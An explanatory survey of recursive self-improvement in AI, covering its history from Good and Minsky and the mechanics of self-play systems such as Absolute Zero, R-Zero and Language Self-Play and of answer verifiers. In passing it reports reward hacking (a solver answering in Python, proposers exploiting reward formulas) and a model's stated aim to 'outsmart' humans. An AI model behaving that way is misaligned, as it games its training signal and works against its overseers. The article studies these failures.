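# Whether AI can learn to solve problems it was never given, and what recursive self-improvement would require

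## The question and the background it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. Statisticians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as speculation, because until recently no program could do much of the work of building programs. AI agents now write code, run experiments and fix research infrastructure at the companies that develop them. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, calls the use of AI for this work "AI R&D automation" in its *Technical primer* (November 2026). People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

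AI systems have mostly learned from problems that people chose, with answers people could check and goals people set. A system that improved itself without help would have to find and solve problems nobody had given it, check its own answers and decide what was worth doing.

### Three senses of "a problem it was never given"

People who disagree about whether AI can solve new problems often mean different things by "new".

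A problem AI "was never given" may mean a new instance of a familiar kind of problem. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, a model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and must change the code so that the bug is fixed and the project's own tests pass. The particular bug may be new to the model, but bug reports and their fixes are among the most common things in its training text. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that models went from low single-digit scores to saturating this test in two years. In this modest sense, AI clearly solves problems it was never given.

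They may instead mean a new kind of problem that people set. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety: roughly, can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rule, which had a floor (how well the weak supervisor does alone) and a ceiling (how well the strong model does after training on correct answers). The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

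(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a method that reaches 75 scores 0.75. The agents scored far higher than two human researchers had, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. How new the problem was is debatable, because the difference between a new instance of a familiar kind of problem and a new kind of problem is a matter of degree. Claude was already familiar with running machine-learning experiments, and only the question lacked a settled answer.

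In the most demanding sense, a problem an AI was never given is one it sets itself. The usual example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed in 2017 to play the board game Go. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that AlphaGo Zero used no data from human games and played itself millions of times. In this method, called self-play, every position it had to solve came from its own moves and those of its copy, and the positions grew harder as it improved. People had still chosen the game and supplied its rules and the definition of a win.

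Choosing which problem to work on is a separate ability from solving an unfamiliar one, and companies look for it in people too. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from "The export button isn't working, please fix it", through finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. The assigned export button fix might turn out to involve a very strange bug, while the self-chosen plan for next quarter might be quite conventional. A self-improving system would have to both choose its problems and solve unfamiliar ones.

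### How current systems learn

A language model such as Claude is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its training begins with predicting text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half produces a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred produces about 4.6. The program shifts the adjustable values slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, then moves on to the next passage.

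Repeating this procedure over more text than anyone could read in a lifetime teaches the network grammar, facts and a good deal of skill at reasoning, without anyone having to write exam questions for it. But people wrote nearly all of the text, at least at first, so the network picks up the problems that people thought worth writing about.

A model that can write a plausible continuation of a mathematical solution may still get it wrong. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training program makes the successful ones more likely. This requires a verifier to decide whether an answer is right, which can be a program run, a proof checker, a test suite or another model. When a machine can reliably check answers without human judgment, the training signal is called a verifiable reward. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers,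 which helps where no such check exists but keeps people in the process.

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the program subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and it adjusts the network accordingly. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning of this sort therefore needs problems that are hard for the model but within its reach, each with a dependable check. As the model improves, the old problems stop being useful, so people or programs have to keep making new ones.

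The latest systems also work as agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes a command, a computer executes it, the output is added to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to whole chains of such actions, with the reward at the end. In Anthropic's example of the work agents now do, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated the obscure debugging flag that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Nobody had told it the method or the answer. The cluster served as the verifier, since a job either crashed or ran. The engineer had still picked the problem, though it was an obvious one with so many jobs crashing.

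### From the ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

The British statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea as early as 1962. He supposed that engineers might build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton and better". They could educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He thought an explosive development in science would follow (Good, 1962).

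Good set out the standard version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later retellings often omit. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes that condition, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century.

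Good's forecast failed, but that alone does not damage his argument. A larger problem is that he starts from a machine that already outdoes people at everything, including choosing good questions and judging the answers. He does not explain how a machine would acquire those abilities.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to that question a year later. In September 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that a program needs two things to improve itself substantially. It needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and "some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one", which is the problem of the verifier. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. He wrote that the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than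 themselves, but that once people had built programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term "seed AI" for a system designed from the outset to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He expected a young seed AI to be weak and to begin by improving small parts of itself, using simple measures of performance that its programmers supplied. People would do most of the improving for a long time. Each gain in intelligence might reveal enough further improvements to produce the next gain, but only at a later stage. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about how abrupt that stage would be, among other things, in a dispute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

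Early writers often pictured a program rewriting its own code. In today's laboratories, self-improvement is more likely to mean a model helping to write the training code, choose the data and run the experiments for a separate model that replaces it. Yampolskiy (2015) allowed for this in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, noting that if successive versions share hardly any code, it is unclear what "self" refers to, and one may as well say the system is trying to create a different and better one. Yampolskiy also set a stricter test, which requires the system to get "better at getting better".

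### Two current definitions

In June 2026, Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In November, the AI Security Institute defined it as full automation of the feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research and that research produces more capable AI, "whereby no human intervention is needed".

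The two differ in meaning, though they sound alike. Anthropic's wording concerns what one system can do. The system must be able to do both the development work, such as writing the code and running the training, and the design work of deciding what to build and which experiments should get the computing power. A system that could do all this would qualify even if its owners never let it. The Institute's wording concerns a whole research process, in which no step may still need a person. Many specialised systems could share the work, even if none could do all of it. A laboratory where AI did everything except decide which result to believe would not qualify under either.

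Neither wording rules out human oversight or sets a minimum speed. In Anthropic's sketch of full recursive self-improvement, people move most of their effort to oversight and verification, while the supply of computing power sets the pace. A system would meet Anthropic's definition if it built a successor one per cent better than itself, even if that successor then built one that was no better. The Institute notes that there are reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

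Autonomy and compounding are therefore separate properties. Gains can build on one another while people remain in the process, as they do to some extent whenever programmers use better software to write better software. A process can also run without people while its gains dwindle. Recursive self-improvement, in the sense given at the start, requires compounding. Anthropic and the Institute also require that the process not need people.

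### The argument in steps

The case that AI could learn its way to a self-sustaining loop has seven steps, each of which can fail on its own.

1. A system makes its own problems, pitched at a difficulty it can learn from. (*How a system sets itself problems and learns from them*)
2. It checks its answers reliably enough to learn from them when nobody has supplied the right ones. (*How a system can check answers nobody has given it*)
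3. The training produces general skill. This requires transfer: what the system gains on one set of problems has to show up on problems of another kind. (*Whether skill carries over to unfamiliar problems*)
4. It learns which problems matter. Researchers call this research taste, the ability to pick questions, experiments and ideas that turn out to be worth the effort. (*Choosing which problems are worth solving*)
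5. It acquires judgement, which is choosing well when the goal is incompletely specified and the outcome uncertain. (*Learning judgement, wisdom and tradeoffs*)
6. It applies all this to AI research, and the systems that result are better at AI research. (*What makes self-improvement recursive* on what would count, *How much AI research AI now does* on the measurements, and *Forecasts of when AI research could run without people* on the dates)
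7. The gains compound, each round making the next larger or quicker, or at least not much smaller or slower. (*When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades*, and *What would make the change sudden or gradual*)

The final step of Good's argument assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit when he restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), and Yampolskiy calls it the proportionality thesis. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a more intelligent designer may only just keep up with the rising difficulty.

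AI research could also speed up without waiting for the earlier steps. People can keep supplying problems and tests while AI does the rest, and Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste. It reasons that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Anthropic also raises the objection that choosing what to work on may matter most. If so, the quality of those choices would still limit the research even if everything else were automated.

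Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who often criticises inflated claims about AI, doubts the later steps. In September 2026, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are all different things, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Narayanan's example was software. AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, they ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan expects research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between that is hard to formalise. One industry's experience is a weak basis for predicting another's, as Narayanan partly concedes by calling the precedent "no guarantee". Narayanan also considers the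 human bottleneck useful because it keeps people involved enough to stay in control, and therefore sees a fully closed loop as a better target for regulation than any threshold of computing power.

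## How a system sets itself problems and learns from them

A system that trained itself would need a constant supply of new problems that get harder as it improves. Most attempts to build one use a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them. The training program then adjusts both according to how well the solver did. One model can play both roles, with a different prompt for each.

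### Self-play before language models

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the early 2000s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explored a pair of agents in which one invented questions for the other to answer. Schmidhuber's later PowerPlay (2011) looks for the simplest task that its current solver cannot do, along with a change to the solver that lets it do the new task without forgetting the old ones. POET (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers while also varying their obstacle courses, and kept only new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard.

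Robotics researchers used a related method called asymmetric self-play. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes its basic rule, which rewards the proposer when the solver fails at a task and rewards the solver when it succeeds. In OpenAI's 2021 version for a robot arm, the proposer set a goal by moving objects around a table, and the solver had to reproduce the arrangement. The goal was always possible because the proposer had just made the arrangement itself.

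AlphaZero, the most famous program in this line, extended AlphaGo Zero's self-play from Go to chess and shogi in 2017. But in a board game, much of the work of setting problems is already done. The rules ensure that every problem makes sense and has a definite result, and playing against a copy of itself keeps the difficulty matched to the program's skill. Since the aim is to win that game, any position that comes up in good play is worth studying.

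A language model that writes its own problems has no equivalent of the rules of Go, so its designers have to find a substitute for everything those rules provided. The model can write a question that has no answer, or one that has several defensible answers. It can also write a question that is far too hard, or one of the right difficulty that teaches it nothing useful for other problems.

### One round of Absolute Zero

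Absolute Zero builds each task from a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. Training begins with a single hand-written program, which returns its input unchanged. The model uses this program as an example to write its own starting set of programs.

In each round, the model reads a few examples from the stock and is prompted to write a program and an input that differ from them. Suppose it writes the input [1, 2, 3] and a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results.

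Python then runs the program and gets 12. The training program discards the proposal if the code crashes, returns nothing, uses software packages that could damage the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, it adds the proposal to the stock. Because Python supplies the answer, the model can set a problem that it could not reliably solve.

The same program can give rise to three kinds of task.

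| Task | What the solver sees | What it must find | What Python accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [1, 2, 3] | The output | 12 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 12 | An input | Any list that produces 12, such as [1, 2, 3] or [6] |
| Induction | Pairs such as [1, 2, 3] → 12 and [5] → 10, with a short description | The program | Any program that also gives the right outputs for hidden pairs |

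For induction, the proposer takes a program already in the stock and writes new inputs for it, along with a message to help the solver. Half of the input-output pairs stay hidden so that the solver cannot pass by writing a program that only lists the cases it has seen.

The model now attempts the tasks as solver. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded. The training program then updates the single model in both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same kind of task, so a good attempt at abduction, for example, does not look bad just because deduction is easier. The next round starts with the improved model and the larger stock.

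### How hard the problems should be

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer earns 0 for no successes, 0.75 for two, 0.125 for seven, and 0 for eight.

Zhao and colleagues say that this formula gives the highest reward to tasks of moderate difficulty. Strictly, the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task solved once in eight attempts, right next to the impossible tasks that earn nothing. In practice, the proposer cannot aim that finely, because a very hard task will often produce no successes at all. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the expected reward over eight attempts is

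(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

where the last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. This is largest when p is about 0.26. So with eight attempts, the rule favours problems that the solver gets right about one time in four, and with more attempts it favours harder ones.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different formula:

1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

This is highest when p is one half and falls off equally on both sides. In R-Zero, p is the share of the solver's attempts that agree with its most common answer, which may differ from the share that are correct. The system sets itself mathematics questions in words and has no program that could compute the answers, so it treats the most common answer as correct. A question that the solver gets wrong in the same way every time therefore counts as easy.

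Two other systems also reward the proposer for problems in the middle of the range. Chen and colleagues give a flat reward of 1 unless the solver's answers all agree or all differ. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a bell-shaped reward curve centred on one half. For eight attempts, the four rules give the following rewards.

| Attempts that succeed, or agree with the most common answer | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning | SPELL |
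|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | cannot occur | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case for one half is that reinforcement learning has most to work with when successes and failures are evenly mixed. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.19 when p is one quarter and about 0.11 when p is one eighth. Huang and colleagues cite a result that relates this variance to the solver's room for improvement:

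D ≥ p(1 − p) / 2β²

Here D measures how far the solver's distribution of answers is from the best one that the training could produce, and β is a setting of the training method. The right-hand side is largest when p is one half. But it is only a lower bound, so the solver might still learn a great deal from a question with p near zero if it happened to find the answer. The result also assumes that the reward is correct. If a question is so ambiguous that the solver reads it one way in half of its attempts and another way in the other half, the question earns the highest possible reward.

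### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, or adjustable values. They tested both on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems that people had written. For the version that Alibaba had specialised for code, the average of the programming and mathematics scores rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems chosen by people, scored 48.6.

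That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The rival model started from the general version of Qwen, which Absolute Zero raised only from 39.8 to 46.8, so human-made problems worked better from that starting point. Among models that started from the code version, the best one trained on human-made problems reached 44.3, about six points behind Absolute Zero. Overall, self-made problems seem to have been about as good as human-made ones for these models.

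Larger models gained more, with the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter code versions improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tests similar to the training tasks, the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-chosen problems. It also sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system that picks its own tasks still needs oversight.

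R-Zero uses longer rounds and starts with two separate copies of one model, called the Challenger and the Solver. In each round, the Challenger trains for five steps while the Solver stays fixed, then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the system keeps the question if between three and seven of the answers agree. The Solver then trains on the kept questions for fifteen steps, treating its most common answer to each one as correct.

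The first round of R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 48.1. The next two rounds raised it to 48.4 and 49.1, but the fourth lowered it to 46.5. A 0.6-billion-parameter version did best after a single round. The project page for *R-Zero* lists a similar pattern for the 8-billion-parameter model, which went from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7. In both of the larger models, the first round produced more than three quarters of the improvement to the best score. When Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for comparison, it scored about three points lower than R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model and one point lower on the 8-billion-parameter model.

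The decline has more than one possible cause. One is that the Solver's most common answer, which serves as the answer key, is wrong more often as the questions get harder. But Huang and colleagues found no particular error rate at which the decline began. The smallest model started getting worse when about 71% of its answer key was right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only about 49% was. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on its own output gradually loses variety and exaggerates its own biases.

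They also tried using a single model for both roles. Its score peaked after the first round and had fallen to 43.9 by the fourth, barely above where it started. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its improvement lasted much longer. This may be because Python supplies the correct answers, so the proposer and solver cannot reinforce each other's errors.

All of these systems depend on people more than their names suggest. "Zero data" means no supplied training problems, but the models had already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, including many exam questions and programming exercises. R-Zero's prompt describes the Challenger as an expert setter of competition mathematics and requests a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, so people had chosen the subject, style and rough level before the Challenger wrote anything.

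### Training from a topic, or from no topic at all

In Self-Questioning Language Models, a person gives the proposer a topic, such as algebra word problems with two unknowns, and the proposer writes questions on it. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver gets a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. For programming, where checking a solution is easier than writing one, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the share of them that its program passes.

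Chen and colleagues tried this on 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication, from 44% to 60% on linear equations, and from 32% to 39% on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. They trained for 100 steps and reported the best score reached during training, so the results do not show whether the gains would have lasted.

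A baseline rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format. Its accuracy on linear equations reached 55%, so about 70% of the gain there may have come from learning how to present an answer. The multiplication result is more convincing because the baseline reached only 83%.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) moved further away from problems with definite answers. Its Challenger writes open-ended instructions like those people give a chatbot, and a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the solver's responses. The solver's reward rises with its score, while the Challenger's reward falls, with no preferred level of difficulty, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

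Kuba and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions reasonably well, and used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's responses with the original's. The original model compared with itself would win a third of the time, lose a third and tie a third. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6%, nearly the same as the 40.9% from ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written instructions. Adding self-play after that training raised the win rate to 43.1%. The model improved a lot on conversational questions but got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests, probably because the Challenger's instructions had a tidy, structured style that real users' requests lack.

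Comparing the two projects raises doubt about whether the proposer needs to learn at all. When Chen and colleagues never updated the proposer, they kept about nine tenths of the gain in multiplication and three quarters of the gain in algebra, but only a third in programming. In Absolute Zero, leaving out the proposer's reward lowered the score by just 1.4 points. Training the proposer mattered more in R-Zero, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 44.4 with questions from an untrained Challenger and 49.1 with questions from a trained one. A good part of the benefit therefore comes from practising on problems of roughly the right kind, which an untrained model can already write. Learning which problems to set has added to that benefit, but so far not a great deal.

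### Why proposers drift, and what has helped

The rewards in these systems depend on how often the solver fails. A system can make the solver fail by finding a problem that needs a new idea, but it is much easier to take an ordinary problem and add more steps, larger numbers or extra conditions. The reward formulas don't distinguish between these two kinds of difficulty.

In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the proposer began with 563 + 247 − 189. By step 20, it had reached 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. This is harder, but the division leaves a remainder, and the solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235. Kuba and colleagues' Challenger started with a sensible question about Montessori schools. After 1,000 iterations, it generated a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a scuba tank, and after 1,500, one for a new programming language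 in under 1,000 characters. Such drift is not inevitable. In Chen and colleagues' study, the programming proposer's problems went from squaring each number in a list to finding the longest stretch of a list without repeats, which is a better problem.

Repetition has a different cause. Once the proposer finds a template that earns a reward, training leads it to produce more questions like it. R-Zero penalizes this by grouping the questions in each batch by how many word sequences they have in common, then subtracting from each question's reward the fraction of the batch that its group makes up. If 32 questions out of 128 resemble one another, each loses 0.25. Without the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score was 45.8 instead of 49.1. Because the method compares wording, it can miss a repeated problem that has been reworded.

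Absolute Zero relies on showing the proposer earlier examples and asking for something different. Removing those examples lowered mathematics scores by about five points. Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding variety and complex code directly, but neither reward made a significant difference. They then tried requiring new programs to build on old ones, hoping that the difficulty would grow by itself, but the model often wrote a program that called the old one and returned its result unchanged. When Chen and colleagues told a model to vary the difficulty and had it write all 6,400 arithmetic questions before training, the questions were less diverse than when it wrote them one at a time during training, and the solver learned less.

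Some runs of Language Self-Play also degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the solver began answering most requests in Python, whatever the request. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Kuba and colleagues kept a penalty for straying too far from the original model. They also had the original model grade each exchange on seven points, such as whether the instruction was clear and the response useful, and rewarded both sides for a high grade. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, though the submarine example suggests that clearly written requests could still be strange.

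Later work has looked more closely at which problems enter the training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Absolute Zero's deduction task with and without a gate that admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B, correctly predicted a program's output about 14% of the time. With the gate, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% for each of the several rewards they used. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% in every case, even when the solver's reward came from running the program.

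The reason is that the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stored a set. The solver could not learn to predict these outputs, so the programs reliably made it fail. To test this explanation, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language in which every program has exactly one possible output. There, a solver whose answers were checked against the true output stayed close to its starting level without a gate, but a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself still got worse.

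Accuracy held up when the gate let through 20% of the bad programs but collapsed at 40%. Pu and colleagues conclude that designers have put too much effort into rewards and too little into filtering. Their experiments support this for problems that a computer can run. It is less clear what the equivalent of running a program twice would be for Kuba and colleagues' open-ended instructions.

A gate keeps out broken problems but lets through dull ones, and most of the newest proposals try to reward something closer to usefulness. *Absolute Zero* calls its reward a measure of learnability, though it depends only on how often the solver fails. *CompassPlay* (2026) bases the proposer's reward on how training on a problem changes the solver. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which deals with optimisation problems, rewards informative structure rather than size, and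 updates what counts as informative as the solver improves. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps R-Zero's formula and its repetition penalty but adds a term for disagreement among several versions of the solver.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's formula is poorly suited to teaching a model to use tools, because the solver's uncertainty about a question is poor evidence that the question needs a tool. Pu and colleagues also describe a method by Bailey and colleagues in which a third role, the Guide, scores problems for relevance. All of these methods need someone to specify what the problems are for, which is easier for tool use than for research, where part of the skill is recognising an interesting question.

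Even with a strict gate, Pu and colleagues' proposer eventually ran out of usable new problems. For the first 160 steps, it contributed new problems and the solver learned quickly. The solver then improved more slowly by revisiting old problems, until it stopped improving at about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the training pool. Relaxing the gate did not help, because the solver lacked valid problems at the right difficulty. When the researchers let in 5% of the bad programs after step 150, accuracy at step 500 was 48% instead of 69%.

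They suggest bringing in outside tasks from time to time. Zhao and colleagues had tried something similar by starting training with a set of human-written programming problems. The model did better at first, but its programming performance levelled off at about the same point as without them, and it was worse at mathematics. Adding outside problems only at the start may not be enough, or the model may learn better from problems in its own style.

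A continuing supply of outside material looks more promising. In SPELL, the proposer writes questions about real documents and keeps receiving new documents. It loses reward if the solver can answer without reading the documents, and its prompt includes recent questions so that it can write harder ones. Yang and colleagues report average gains of 13.9, 14.4 and 9.1 points on questions about long documents for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a proposer and a solver to train agents that search for information, and the agents match or beat strong agents trained on human-written questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses no outside material, even for images. A proposer invents a scene and a question, and a third role writes code to draw the scene.

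## How a system can check answers nobody has given it

In Absolute Zero, Python supplies the right answers, but for most problems no program can. A system needs some other verifier for those problems, and if that verifier accepts wrong answers, training teaches the system to give them.

### Getting out more than was put in

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, disputes a version of the old objection that self-improvement must stall because a system cannot get out more than people put in. AI researchers called this version the "bootstrap fallacy". For decades they had built programs that learned for a while and then stopped improving at a disappointing level, and many concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible. Hall argues that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. He adds that science as a whole has no obvious limit, even though individual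 scientists do. But both of his examples have a check from outside, since organisms survive or die and experiments work or fail.

Information theory makes the objection more exact. By its usual measures, a fixed calculation cannot add information to its input, so a model would seem to gain nothing from data it computed itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know the best move in every Go position from the rules alone, but a real program has to work the moves out, and AlphaZero's network stores the results. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, though they caution that a high value does not guarantee that the structure will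 help with any particular task.

Computation can only derive the consequences of what a system already has. It cannot reveal the mass of a planet that nobody has observed. To learn that, the system needs an observation or an experiment, which adds information even by the usual measures.

A system can also improve because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Factoring 8,633 by hand takes about two dozen trial divisions, but confirming that it equals 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts on average. If it makes eight attempts and a perfect checker picks the best one, it will have a right answer about 66% of the time instead of 12.5%. Training the model on the answers that pass then improves its ordinary performance. The gain disappears if the checker cannot tell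 right answers from wrong ones, or if the model writes the same answer every time.

### Proofs, programs and experiments

A proof checker is the most reliable verifier. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. But it checks the proof of the formal statement, which may not be the statement people had in mind. For example, if a theorem covers all numbers with a certain property, and a mistake in the definition means that no number has it, the theorem is trivially true and the checker will accept a worthless proof. A rejection shows only that this particular proof failed the check, since the theorem may still have a valid one.

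Few claims about better AI systems can be usefully stated in formal terms. Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that could rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) ("How does AI teach itself?") that such a proof is nearly impossible in real engineering. The later Darwin Gödel Machine instead runs each new version of itself on programming tests.

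Running a program shows what it does on one input, and a test suite covers only a finite list of inputs. A sorting function that drops repeated entries can pass every test if none of the test lists contains repeats. Speed measurements can also mislead. AIDE², an agent from the start-up Weco that rewrites the code of AI research agents, at first produced many false speed-ups when working on programs for graphics chips.

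A physical experiment can catch mistakes in a theory that a simulation built on that theory would repeat. But it shows only what happened in one set-up, and its instruments can be faulty. With 100 trials, luck can easily move a success rate near 50% by ten percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes about 10,000 trials. Experiments on AI models have the same difficulty. A drug trial can take years, but some physical checks are quick. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) ("Recursive self-improvement"), a survey on a Chinese technology news site, reports that a system called JARVIS completed the development loop for a 60-hertz filter by itself, achieving 50.6 decibels of attenuation in the first round.

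### Voting among the model's own answers

Without an outside check, a system can answer the same question several times and treat its most common answer as correct, as R-Zero does. This shows only which answer the model tends to give, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such a consensus does not independently guarantee that the answer is correct.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples, one particular wrong answer in 50%, and other wrong answers in the remaining 10%. In a typical set of ten samples, the common wrong answer gets five votes and the right one gets four. The training program therefore gives a reward of 1 to those five wrong answers and 0 to the rest. After it subtracts the average reward of 0.5, each of the five counts +0.5 and each right answer −0.5. With a true verifier, each right answer would have counted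 +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4.

If nothing else in the training counteracts this, the wrong answer becomes more common and wins the next vote more easily. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and tries to break it by giving more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool. Taking more samples makes the right answer less likely to win. It wins by luck about 30% of the time with ten samples, about 18% with 64, and almost never with 1,000. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that training on a single question in this way eventually makes the model give its most common answer every time, whether or not it is right.

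Wrong majorities are much more common on hard questions. Huang and colleagues took 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the system's own labels with answers from GPT-4o. The labels were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions had become harder, since the first-round Solver scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third.

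Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, found a similar decline in another system that sets its own questions, using DeepSeek-R1's answers as the reference. They also tried a stricter check. For each of its two most common answers, the model is told that the answer is wrong and solves the problem again. The system keeps the question only if the two new answers agree.

| Round | R-Zero, GPT-4o as reference | R-Zero, Gemini as reference | R-Zero with one model in both roles | AERO, majority vote | AERO, stricter check |
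|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 63% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 47% | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 33% | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | – | 42% | 34% | 43% | 61% |
| 5 | – | – | – | 35% | 51% |

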